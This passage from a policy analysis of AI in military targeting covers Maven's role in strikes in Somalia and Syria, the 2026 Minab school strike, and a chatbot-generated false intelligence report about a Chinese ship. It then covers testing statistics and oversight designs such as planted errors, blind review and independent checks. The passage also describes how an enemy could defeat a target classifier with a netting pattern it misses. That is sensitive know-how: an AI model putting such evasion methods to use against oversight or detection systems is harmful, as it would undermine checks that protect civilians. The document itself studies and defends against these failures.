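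Dividing the harm by the number of strikes would correct for the faster pace, but it might leave out harm that Maven caused. If Maven helped staff find more targets, it led to some of the extra strikes, and the harm from those strikes counts as an effect of Maven even if each strike was as accurate as before. Comparing Somalia with a similar campaign without Maven would help, but the obvious candidates, Iraq and Syria, received it in the same month.

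It is also unclear how much the analysts in Somalia relied on Maven, since they had stopped using an early version. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, which suggests that practice there was looser whether or not analysts used AI.

The analysis is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused more civilian harm. It is somewhat better evidence that AI did not make the strikes much safer, because a large improvement should be hard to miss. But a faster campaign under looser rules could hide a benefit as easily as it could make Maven look harmful.

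### A van near Barisha

Shabibi also describes a single attack in which Maven's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was being driven home by two friends after a day at an olive press.

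Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on the vehicle. The two friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were civilians, as Barakat told NPR, people made the mistake of treating the vehicle as a threat. But without the detection, they probably would not have noticed it. Software that finds more objects gives people more objects to judge, and a commander has hardly any time during a raid to learn who is in a van.

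The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation and never released the results.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab left far more evidence. The error behind it also went back much further, and somebody could have corrected it in almost any year.

According to The New Arab, satellite images from 2013 show the school and an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The US target database still described the school as part of the base.

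That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on staff entering updates by hand. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement is years behind schedule, that US government auditors had criticised it in 2020, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. This is why the analyst who noticed in 2019 that the site had changed could record the change without correcting the target entry.

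Later reviews of the building reportedly relied on seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence and the new entrance. Newer images would have helped, but someone also needed to check the old ones for signs of a school.

The Defense Intelligence Agency then passed the entry to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The entry's coding labelled the building a military target, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. After that, the error looked like an official fact. Military lawyers examine target lists, but a lawyer who reads "naval facility" will judge whether attacking a naval facility is lawful.

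Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the next check, in which people review each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had asked for this. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. It is also unclear whether anyone used it, though a former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

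The most damaging claim, which Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings to recheck old intelligence in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If his sources are right, this was the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode a correct warning from the software. Nobody has said publicly how many of the targets carried the same warning. If most of them did, the warning would have given commanders little help in deciding which ones to recheck.

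Tomahawk missiles hit the school during classes on the morning of 28 February 2026. A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates planners give it, so the missiles hit where their operators intended, and nobody at this stage had a reason to call them off.

The images, the missile fragments and the school's website are public. The accounts of the database, the analyst's note and the warnings come from unnamed officials, although several news organisations have reported parts of the same story. The site's status is still disputed. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active IRGC [Revolutionary Guard] cruise missile base". Al-Monitor (2026) contrasted this claim with archived pages from the school's website, which show the school next to the Guard's compound. Just Security accepts that the Guard's naval buildings on the same block were lawful targets and treats the school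 building as the real question.

### The number of dead

Counts of the dead still differ. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Seventy-three of the pupils were boys, although many reports call it a girls' school. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes a list of 157 people that the group compiled by name from public sources.

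Iranian state media gave a higher total, as did a July 2026 letter from US senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) and an early OPB report, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

| Count | Children | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, in Crust News | 120, and one unborn | 35 | 156 |
| Airwars, by name | 123 | 34 | 157 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 | 14 | 182 |
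| US senators, in the letter from the Office of Senator Schiff | About 120 | Not given | At least 175 |
| OPB, March 2026 | Not given | Not given | At least 165 |

The first two counts are the most detailed and nearly agree, so the best estimate of the total is about 156. But they may share some sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. In July, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), nobody had yet established a complete list of the dead or the number of munitions. Later reports put the number of munitions at two.

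### Were people or AI to blame?

Within days of the strike, critics suspected that AI was to blame. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, instead blamed the people who build target lists years in advance. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab was a fixed target on an old list. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in war.

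The record supports their claim that the error began with a database entry that nobody updated. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 had a similar cause, since the databases that should have prevented it didn't contain the embassy's new address. Albergotti adds that software might have prevented the Minab strike, because an internet search would have turned up the school. This is plausible, but commanders reportedly ignored the warnings they had, and they might have ignored one from an automatic search too.

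But his article appeared in March, before CNN reported on the bypassed warnings and before anything leaked from the full inquiry. In September, Bloomberg reported the inquiry's findings, citing officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists them as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also includes reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes.

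It is hard to say what "overreliance" means here without knowing what the AI did with this target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. Software that moved the compound up a ranking, or summarised its file without mentioning the age of the images, would have contributed much more to the strike than software that only matched a missile to a target people had already chosen.

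The best argument against AI is that it lets forces attack faster, which can remove a check even when the software makes no error. Without Maven, US forces would probably have struck fewer than 1,000 targets in a day, and planners who can attack only 300 have more reason to ask which ones they are certain of.

But the force had months to prepare the first day's list. If rechecking one target takes an analyst two hours, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. That is little work for a force about to start a war, and even a much slower check would have been feasible. Staff reportedly ran out of time to update everything before the strikes began, which suggests that the causes were too few analysts and a deadline that commanders chose. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify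 its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs.

OPB reports that soon after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary, he drastically cut back another safeguard, a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent mistaken attacks on civilians.

The evidence suggests that people were responsible for both the false entry and the decision to go ahead without a recheck. AI probably made it easier to plan an attack too large for the remaining staff to check in the time they had. How much difference that made to this building depends on details that the Pentagon has not released.

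### An unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of the damage assessment, in which they check whether a weapon hit and damaged its intended target. Their work indicated that the United States was responsible. In the usual third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the imagery and other intelligence to explain what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered that review by early July.

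A US official told Cohen that a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage, because the inquiry needed to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been examining the results of its own database entry. Cohen's other sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time. They also said that Central Command had let only a few officers see what the investigators learned from interviews. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran therefore could not use that information to avoid another mistake.

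The general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command kept it. In July the senators asked for the complete, unredacted investigation. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran for the attack, said that month that he didn't think a conclusive report was possible.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. It concluded that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

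The last news of the Pentagon's own report came in mid-October, when Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) carried the same account. No release had been reported by early December. CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in those elections and have promised to investigate Hegseth's handling of the Pentagon, so the findings may still come out through that investigation. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures and added AI checks of old intelligence.

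### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military prepared to stop a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September 2026, citing four unnamed sources. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

Two of CNN's four sources said that armed troops were planning to board the ship, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. An analyst at special operations command then found that AI had generated the report behind the operation, and the military called it off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

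That last remark is one person's judgement. Nobody can know how China would have answered a boarding, and it might have responded with a protest. The military has not publicly confirmed the story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, and that CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going.

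Public accounts also omit the facts most useful for judging the reviewers: what evidence the chatbot had, how many people read the report before the aircraft took off, and what made the second analyst suspicious. The analyst may have compared the report with its sources, recognised the style of a chatbot, or asked the author where the claim came from. Each possibility would suggest a different way to catch such errors.

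Keating's view that the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias goes further than the evidence. The first analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, but if it had misread a document in a language the analyst didn't know, the analyst may have had no contrary evidence to overlook. The officers who planned the boarding may not have known that AI was involved. In that case they trusted a colleague's report, as officers did before chatbots existed.

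Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from or to explain the uncertainty to others. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. Similarly, once the outdated label on the school in Minab became an official target code, its source was no longer visible.

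The kind of operation may partly explain why the error was caught. Intercepting a ship takes hours, and a ship is hard to hide in the meantime. Boarding it would have been very dangerous, but the boarding party would have seen the cargo before anyone destroyed it, whereas a missile strike based on the same evidence would have left only wreckage.

The ship case is also a kind of success that rarely becomes public. When a reviewer rejects a wrong target, there is usually no crater, inquiry or news story, so the known cases probably make reviewers look worse than they are. We can't tell from them what share of errors reviewers catch. On the other hand, a false report about a less sensitive target might have gone through without a second look, and its readers might never have found out it was false.

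### Where someone could have caught the error

| Case | Where the error arose | Best chance to catch it | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Lavender's score, or a loose definition of a militant | An analyst with time to study the person's file | Officers spent about 20 seconds, which the military disputes |
| Barisha | A commander's reading of a correct detection | A closer look at who was in the van | The commander called in the attack during a raid |
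| Minab | An outdated database entry | Any recheck in the months before the war | Commanders bypassed warnings that the data were old |
| Chinese ship | A chatbot's answer in an intelligence report | The author, before sending the report | Another analyst found the error with aircraft in the air |

Somalia is missing from the table because no public evidence links a particular strike there to a particular error by Maven.

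In three of these cases, the person who gave the final approval was in a poor position to find the mistake. The officer with 20 seconds saw a name, the commander near Barisha had to run a raid, and whoever ordered the launch at Minab had a list that other people had already checked. An analyst had a better chance of finding it earlier, when they could still open the file or compare two photographs. Requiring another approval just before the launch would have done little in any of these cases.

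The ship shows that a late check can work if the reviewer has another source of information, and so does a Soviet false alarm in 1983. A computer system reported a US missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether it was real. He judged it to be a false alarm. He later explained that the system showed only a handful of missiles, while he expected a real first strike to involve many more, and that ground radar had not confirmed them.

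The second source also existed at Minab. The analyst's note had been in a government system for about seven years, the school had a website, and the commanders had months to look at either.

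## How can errors be found before use and during operations?

Armed forces can look for a machine's errors by testing it before anyone relies on it and by building checks into its daily use. Unlike the officers who chose targets in Gaza and Iran, testers know the right answers in advance, and nobody dies when the software gets one wrong. But they need surprisingly many trials to show that a serious error is rare.

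### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers show a classifier 300 harmless trucks, and it labels none of them a launcher. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky in their choice of trucks. If the classifier gets a share *p* of harmless trucks wrong, the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

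(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a classifier has no failures in *n* independent trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Testers therefore need 300 trials without a failure to support a rate below 1 per cent, and 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the classifier fails even once or twice, they need many more trials to support the same claim.

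| Failures in the test | Trials needed to support "below 1%" | Trials needed to support "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 63,000 |

Running 30,000 live trials at ten a day would take more than eight years. This kind of testing is especially impractical for rare disasters, such as Patriot batteries shooting down friendly aircraft. The Army would have needed about 60,000 sorties without such a shootdown to show beforehand that the rate would be below one in 20,000, roughly the rate in Iraq. That is more sorties than the coalition flew in the campaign. The Army would have learned more by testing the system's parts. Exercises had already revealed, without that many flights, that the friend-or-foe equipment performed badly.

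The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames of one truck driving down a road are closer to one trial than to 300. The result holds only for the conditions tested. The classifier that did well on open ground, for example, did badly in towns. If testers spread 300 error-free trials evenly over ten kinds of district, each kind gets 30, which supports only the claim that the error rate there is below 10 per cent.

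A computer can run 30,000 simulated trials overnight, but a simulation can represent only what engineers thought to include. If they never include a farmer's truck carrying pipes on a rack, the software will never be tested on one, however long the simulation runs.

### Enemies, updates and other machines

The rule of three assumes that cases in war will come from the same mix as cases in the test, but an enemy will try to change that mix. Suppose a classifier misses launchers under one in every 1,000 netting patterns. A test with 300 randomly chosen patterns has a 74 per cent chance of finding no misses. An enemy who discovers the bad pattern can then put it on every launcher, raising the miss rate from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100. Testers can prepare for this with a red team, a group that plays the enemy and searches for weaknesses. The red team produces a list of weaknesses rather than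 a failure rate, and the list may leave out the one the enemy finds.

Software updates weaken the guarantee too. The 30,000 trials tested the old version, and retraining a model to recognise tanks in snow may change how it classifies trucks in sunshine. Developers released a new version every 90 days for the 18th Airborne Corps. At that rate, running 30,000 live trials on each version would require more than 300 trials a day. Engineers can automatically rerun stored images, which catches many new faults, but the more versions a team tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Suppose a team tests 20 versions, each on 300 new images, and every version has a true failure rate of 1 per cent. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors, so the chance that at least one makes none is about 63 per cent. If the team fields that version and reports only its test, readers will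 see no sign of its 1 per cent failure rate. A final set of images that the developers have never seen, and may use only once, guards against this.

Systems that pass tests alone can also fail when used together. Ten programs form 45 pairs, so testing each pair 300 times would take 13,500 trials, and testing groups of three would take more. The false missile that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F-18 reportedly came from interference between radars, which a test of a single battery could not have revealed. Testers also cannot obtain the enemy's software to see how the two sides' machines react to each other.

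### Faults that begin with the contract

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that theories of military accidents should start earlier, with how armed forces buy and develop systems. One well-known theory holds that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to fail sometimes, and its main rival holds that disciplined organisations can run them safely. Both concentrate on systems already in service. In the traditional method, which software engineers call "waterfall", officials write the requirements first, a contractor spends years meeting them, and operators try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. A confusing altitude display can reach a ship's control room because the people who have to read it under pressure had no say in its design.

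Ding supports the argument with four cases: the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns, the *John McCain* collision and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. In Kabul, his contrasting case, developers in close contact with users kept flight-planning software working during the airlift. Four cases can't establish how much the method of development matters, and errors in planning software for transport aircraft are easier to recover from than errors in air defence. Still, the argument is a good reason to consider operators' complaints in testing alongside failure counts. It also conflicts with the rule of three, because developers who respond quickly to users produce more versions, each with fewer trials.

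The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has urged the Pentagon to combine frequent releases with continuous testing. It recommended test plans that use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of a weapon that engineers update as the real one changes. The Pentagon agreed, and GAO says officials planned to revise the relevant policies by the end of 2026.

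### The Pentagon's testing office

The US military also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether new weapons work before troops receive them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff. CBS News reported at the time that the office was evaluating more than 230 weapon systems. Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, said the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress.

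Reports differ on the size of the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, whereas other accounts describe the whole staff falling from 94 to 45. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, including some programmes they lacked the expertise to oversee. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

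The gap is widest for fast-tracked weapons, which skip some of the usual steps. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports in August. Officials say the cuts to the office will save money.

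These findings cover weapons of every kind, and GAO did not identify an AI system that failed because of the cuts. But a claim such as "no failures in 300 trials" means little without knowing the test conditions, how many earlier versions there were, and which failures the testers excluded. Without published reports, people outside the government can no longer look up these details.

### Checking everything and checking well

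Because testing leaves rare errors undiscovered, someone has to look for them during operations. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that a person can intervene usefully only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. A reviewer who lacks either is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. The paper also distinguishes correcting single outputs from monitoring a system's results over days or weeks, two jobs that call for different people with different data.

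Checking every output works badly when there are many. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about learning where the AI tended to go wrong and concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were small, concerned exams rather than targets, and recorded how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. Concentrating on borderline cases would also miss high-confidence errors such as the pipe truck, which scored 0.91, so reviewers need ways to find those too.

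### Practice with wrong advice

Instructors can train reviewers by mixing known errors, such as mislabelled trucks, into the queue during an exercise, recording who approves them and showing each reviewer the result soon afterwards. Reviewers rarely get this feedback in war. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a civilian version of this training in 2008 with 24 people who used a diagnostic aid to run a simulated plant. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not fully.

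Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the cadets' low error rate in the aircraft experiment as further support for training. The headline overstates the result, because the researchers compared cadets with civilians and did not randomly assign anyone to training. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military. The cadets were also more likely than civilians to look at the tool's confidence indicators. That habit helps if the confidence is well calibrated, but it would make matters worse in the case of the pipe truck.

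Planted errors can help train a headquarters, and they are also the only method described here that lets a commander estimate how many errors nobody noticed. Suppose supervisors add 50 known errors to a day's queue and reviewers catch 20, or 40 per cent. If the reviewers also correctly reject 200 real recommendations that day, the queue probably contained about 500 real errors, of which about 300 got through.

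The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Supervisors can plant only mistakes they have thought of, and if these are easier to spot than the real ones, the estimate will overstate how well the headquarters catches errors. The software must also remove every planted target before it can reach an aircraft, which is a good reason to keep the method to exercises until that step has proved reliable. Bainbridge's warning that staged failures destroy trust applies mainly to frequent ones. If the planted errors are about as common as real ones, reviewers should learn to trust the software about as much as its accuracy warrants.

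### Judging before seeing the label

A platform can also hide the machine's label until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The analyst would look at the truck and write "farm vehicle, probably pipes" before seeing the yellow box. If the two differed, the analyst would look again. In a 2021 online experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones lowest, so busy staff may look for ways around them.

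The method takes extra time and doesn't suit every task. If the software is meant to find three trucks in 1,000 square kilometres of imagery, an analyst who must search without the boxes loses most of the benefit. A person who commits to a wrong answer may also defend it, as the Australian trainees might have done with the camera they mistook for a weapon.

A headquarters could use the method on a sample instead. Of 10,000 recommendations a day, it might send a random 200 to reviewers who can't see the labels and have 12 minutes for each. That takes 40 hours, or a full day's work for four of its 20 reviewers. If the sample includes images in which the software marked nothing, it can also reveal missed launchers.

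### Dates and explanations

Reviewers can judge a target better if the screen shows where each piece of evidence came from and how old it is. Age matters because buildings change use. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change use each year, about 2 per cent of the entries will be wrong after a year and 18 per cent after ten.

The Minab case supports showing the dates of target data, but it also shows that dates alone achieve little. The New York Times reported that officers were already supposed to verify older data with fresh imagery. As Albergotti notes, reviewers who didn't compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, cites CNN's reporting that both of the military's target databases indicated that the information on Iran needed updating before use. Staff had too little time, so they updated the most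 threatening targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. That order was sensible for protecting US forces, but it left fixed sites until last, and some of their entries were a decade old.

Dates can also mislead. If the screen shows when someone last edited the entry, a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake makes ten-year-old intelligence look new. The reviewer needs the date of the newest image and the date a person last compared that image with the entry.

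Explaining an individual label can make a wrong answer more convincing, as with the highlighted rack of tubes described earlier. Information about the software's record may help more. For example, a note beside the yellow box could tell the operator that one in five boxes with this score in farm districts had turned out to be wrong. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues also wanted to know what the AI was good and bad at. However, the headquarters can write such a note only if someone has checked a sample of earlier boxes on the ground.

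### A second source or a second model

An independent source can expose an error that no one could find by studying the first image alone. For the pipe truck, that source could be a radio intercept, a phone call to someone in the village or a photograph from the roadside. Human Rights Watch's *US school attack findings show need for reform* (2026) notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by relying on multiple intelligence sources and on teams that advised on the civilian environment. Such sources are slow and sometimes unavailable, and two reports may repeat the same original claim.

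A second AI model is much cheaper than a person in the village, but it may repeat the first one's error if it learned from the same data. Training rewards both models for finding whatever separates "launcher" from "not launcher" in the same pictures. If every rack of tubes in those pictures belonged to a launcher, both will learn that tubes mean launchers, even if their internal designs differ. If labellers marked pipe trucks as launchers, both will learn that too. When the models make the same error, the analyst sees them agree and becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

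Suppose the first model makes 50 errors, 30 from a gap in its training data and 20 from chance, such as a blurred frame. A second model with the same training data catches nearly all the chance errors but few of those caused by the gap. Checking against radio intercepts catches 60 per cent of each kind.

| Source of the first model's error | Errors | Caught by a second model | Caught by radio intercepts |
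|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the shared training data | 30 | 3 | 18 |
| Chance | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 21 | 30 |

These invented numbers show why a mediocre independent check can catch more errors than an excellent one that shares the first model's blind spots. A test whose images had the same gap would not reveal this, because most of the errors in it would be chance errors, and the second model catches 90 per cent of those.

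Language models make some of the same mistakes even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors. A second chatbot's agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that the first one is right. An officer who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's report on a ship's cargo should give it the original documents and ask it for evidence against the report's claim.

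### Limits and the ability to abort

Commanders can limit the damage from undiscovered errors by restricting where a weapon may act, for how long and against which targets. Suppose a drone searches a wide area for two hours, passes over 400 civilian vehicles and mistakes 0.5 per cent of them for tanks. That is two mistakes per flight on average. If it searched a tenth of the area for a quarter of the time, with the same error rate and evenly spread traffic, it would pass over about ten civilian vehicles and mistake one for a tank about once in 20 flights. A smaller area also reduces the number of conditions in which the weapon must be tested.

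Limits on the type of target are weaker, because they usually depend on the same classifier. A rule that a drone may attack only tanks does not protect a tractor that the software has labelled a tank. For the same reason, the Patriot crew's limited permission to fire did not protect the British Tornado in 2003. Limits on area and time don't depend on the classifier, but they require knowing who is in the area, and civilians can walk into it after launch. A drone can also leave the area if its navigation fails under jamming.

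The ability to abort gives people a last chance to act on new information, but it requires a working link and a quick response. If a crew needs 40 seconds to notice an error and 20 to send the order, it can stop a missile only while more than a minute of flight remains, so crews should rehearse aborts and time them. Designers must also decide what the weapon does when the link fails, because an enemy can jam the link to prevent an abort if the weapon carries on, or to stop the attack if it turns back.

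A supervisor also needs more than an abort button. Faas and colleagues cite earlier research that lists four requirements: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over one's own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Whoever launched the missiles at Minab may have been able to call them off, but nobody at that stage knew that the building was a school.

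### What changed in Maven after Minab

The overhaul that followed the Minab strike is the most detailed public example of these remedies. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven that US Central Command made with Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for the system. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

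At Minab, such a recheck could have turned up much more than the fence and the separate entrance. According to Xinhua's summary, an image from December 2025 apparently showed many people playing in the yard. Military Times reports that the school was also active on social media. Software that compared the image and the school's online activity with the entry could have flagged the contradiction in minutes and sent it to an analyst.

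Using software to choose which targets to recheck could save a lot of labour. Suppose ten of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian buildings, and a full check takes an analyst two hours per target. Checking them all would take 2,000 hours. If the software flags nine of the ten and also flags 10 per cent of the other 990, analysts have 108 targets to check, and fifty analysts could do those 216 hours of work in an afternoon. More than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, and one civilian building would still get through, but without any recheck all ten would.

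The recheck could fail in several ways. Defense One (2026) notes that Maven draws on military databases as well as open sources. If the recheck uses the old database entry as evidence, it may only compare the entry with itself. A village clinic may leave no trace online, so analysts shouldn't treat the lack of a flag as proof that a building is military. An enemy could also create a website for a fake school to protect a base, which is a reason to examine flagged targets more closely instead of automatically taking them off the target list.

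Maven can't change the military's official databases, so correctly flagging an error doesn't fix it there. If an analyst rejects the school as a target but nobody corrects the entry, another headquarters can copy the same error the next day. Someone must have the authority to correct the database and a deadline for doing it.

The checks may also not be independent of the system being checked. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If that is correct, the platform that recommended the site now helps to check such recommendations. That can work if the recheck uses newer images and different information, but not if it only runs similar software on the same file.

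No public figures show how many errors the new Maven has caught or how often its flags are wrong. A fair test would mix real military sites with sites that had changed function and that the engineers hadn't seen while building the tool. The Minab school would be a poor test case because the engineers designed the changes with it in mind.

### Warnings that commanders can't skip

Warnings help only if commanders are not allowed to skip them. Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they had, so better ones would not necessarily have saved the school.

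Tesla had a similar problem with its drivers. Kahn and colleagues describe how the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, after regulators had examined nearly 1,000 crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update. The update made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still ignore some of the new safety features, and regulators opened another investigation four months later.

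A targeting platform could go further and withhold a fixed target from strike planners until someone had compared it with an image less than, say, 90 days old. The rule could exempt immediate threats, such as a launcher about to fire, because commanders would rightly object that a rigid rule could lead to deaths in such an emergency. A building that has been on a list for ten years is seldom so urgent. Any other exception could require approval and a written reason from a named officer outside the command that wants the strike.

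Such a rule will fail if it produces more work than the staff can do. If 900 of 1,000 targets carry the warning just before a war, commanders will press for a blanket exemption. For the rule to work, they would have to accept a shorter list. If analysts can recheck only 300 targets in time, the first day's attack would have 300 targets. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war already require forces to verify targets and to cancel or suspend an attack found to be unlawful. A block in the software would make the duty to verify harder to neglect under pressure.

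### Recording near misses

A near miss is an error that someone caught in time, such as the false report about the Chinese ship. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they reveal a fault sooner. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 leads to a wrong strike and one in 500 to a near miss. By the rule of three, a headquarters has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one near miss within 1,500 recommendations, but it needs 30,000 recommendations for the same chance of seeing a wrong strike.

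To learn from a near miss, a headquarters has to record what the machine produced, what the reviewer noticed and which source exposed the error. Someone then has to compare records from many headquarters, because 20 analysts who each reject one pipe truck may not realise they have met the same fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this long-term oversight from the correction of single outputs. A rise in reports may mean that the software has got worse or that staff have become more willing to report.

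Secrecy and fear of punishment both make such records harder to keep. Cohen reports that after Minab, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from the people involved. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. Commands face even less pressure to explain near misses, which leave no victims.

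US civil aviation encourages honest reporting by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and controllers. A military version would need an office outside the command that chose the targets, with access to records of the targets that reviewers rejected as well as those that forces struck.

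## Should autonomy be limited when its errors are hard to see?

Some errors will stay hidden until they do harm, however carefully an armed force tests a system and records its near misses. In response, some governments want to ban certain autonomous weapons, while others would let commanders decide how much autonomy to allow in each mission.

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, already apply to every attack. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties fall on the people who plan and launch the attack, whatever weapon they use. But the law doesn't set a maximum error rate for a classifier or specify how much a commander must know about the classifier before relying on it.

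### Banning weapons that nobody can predict

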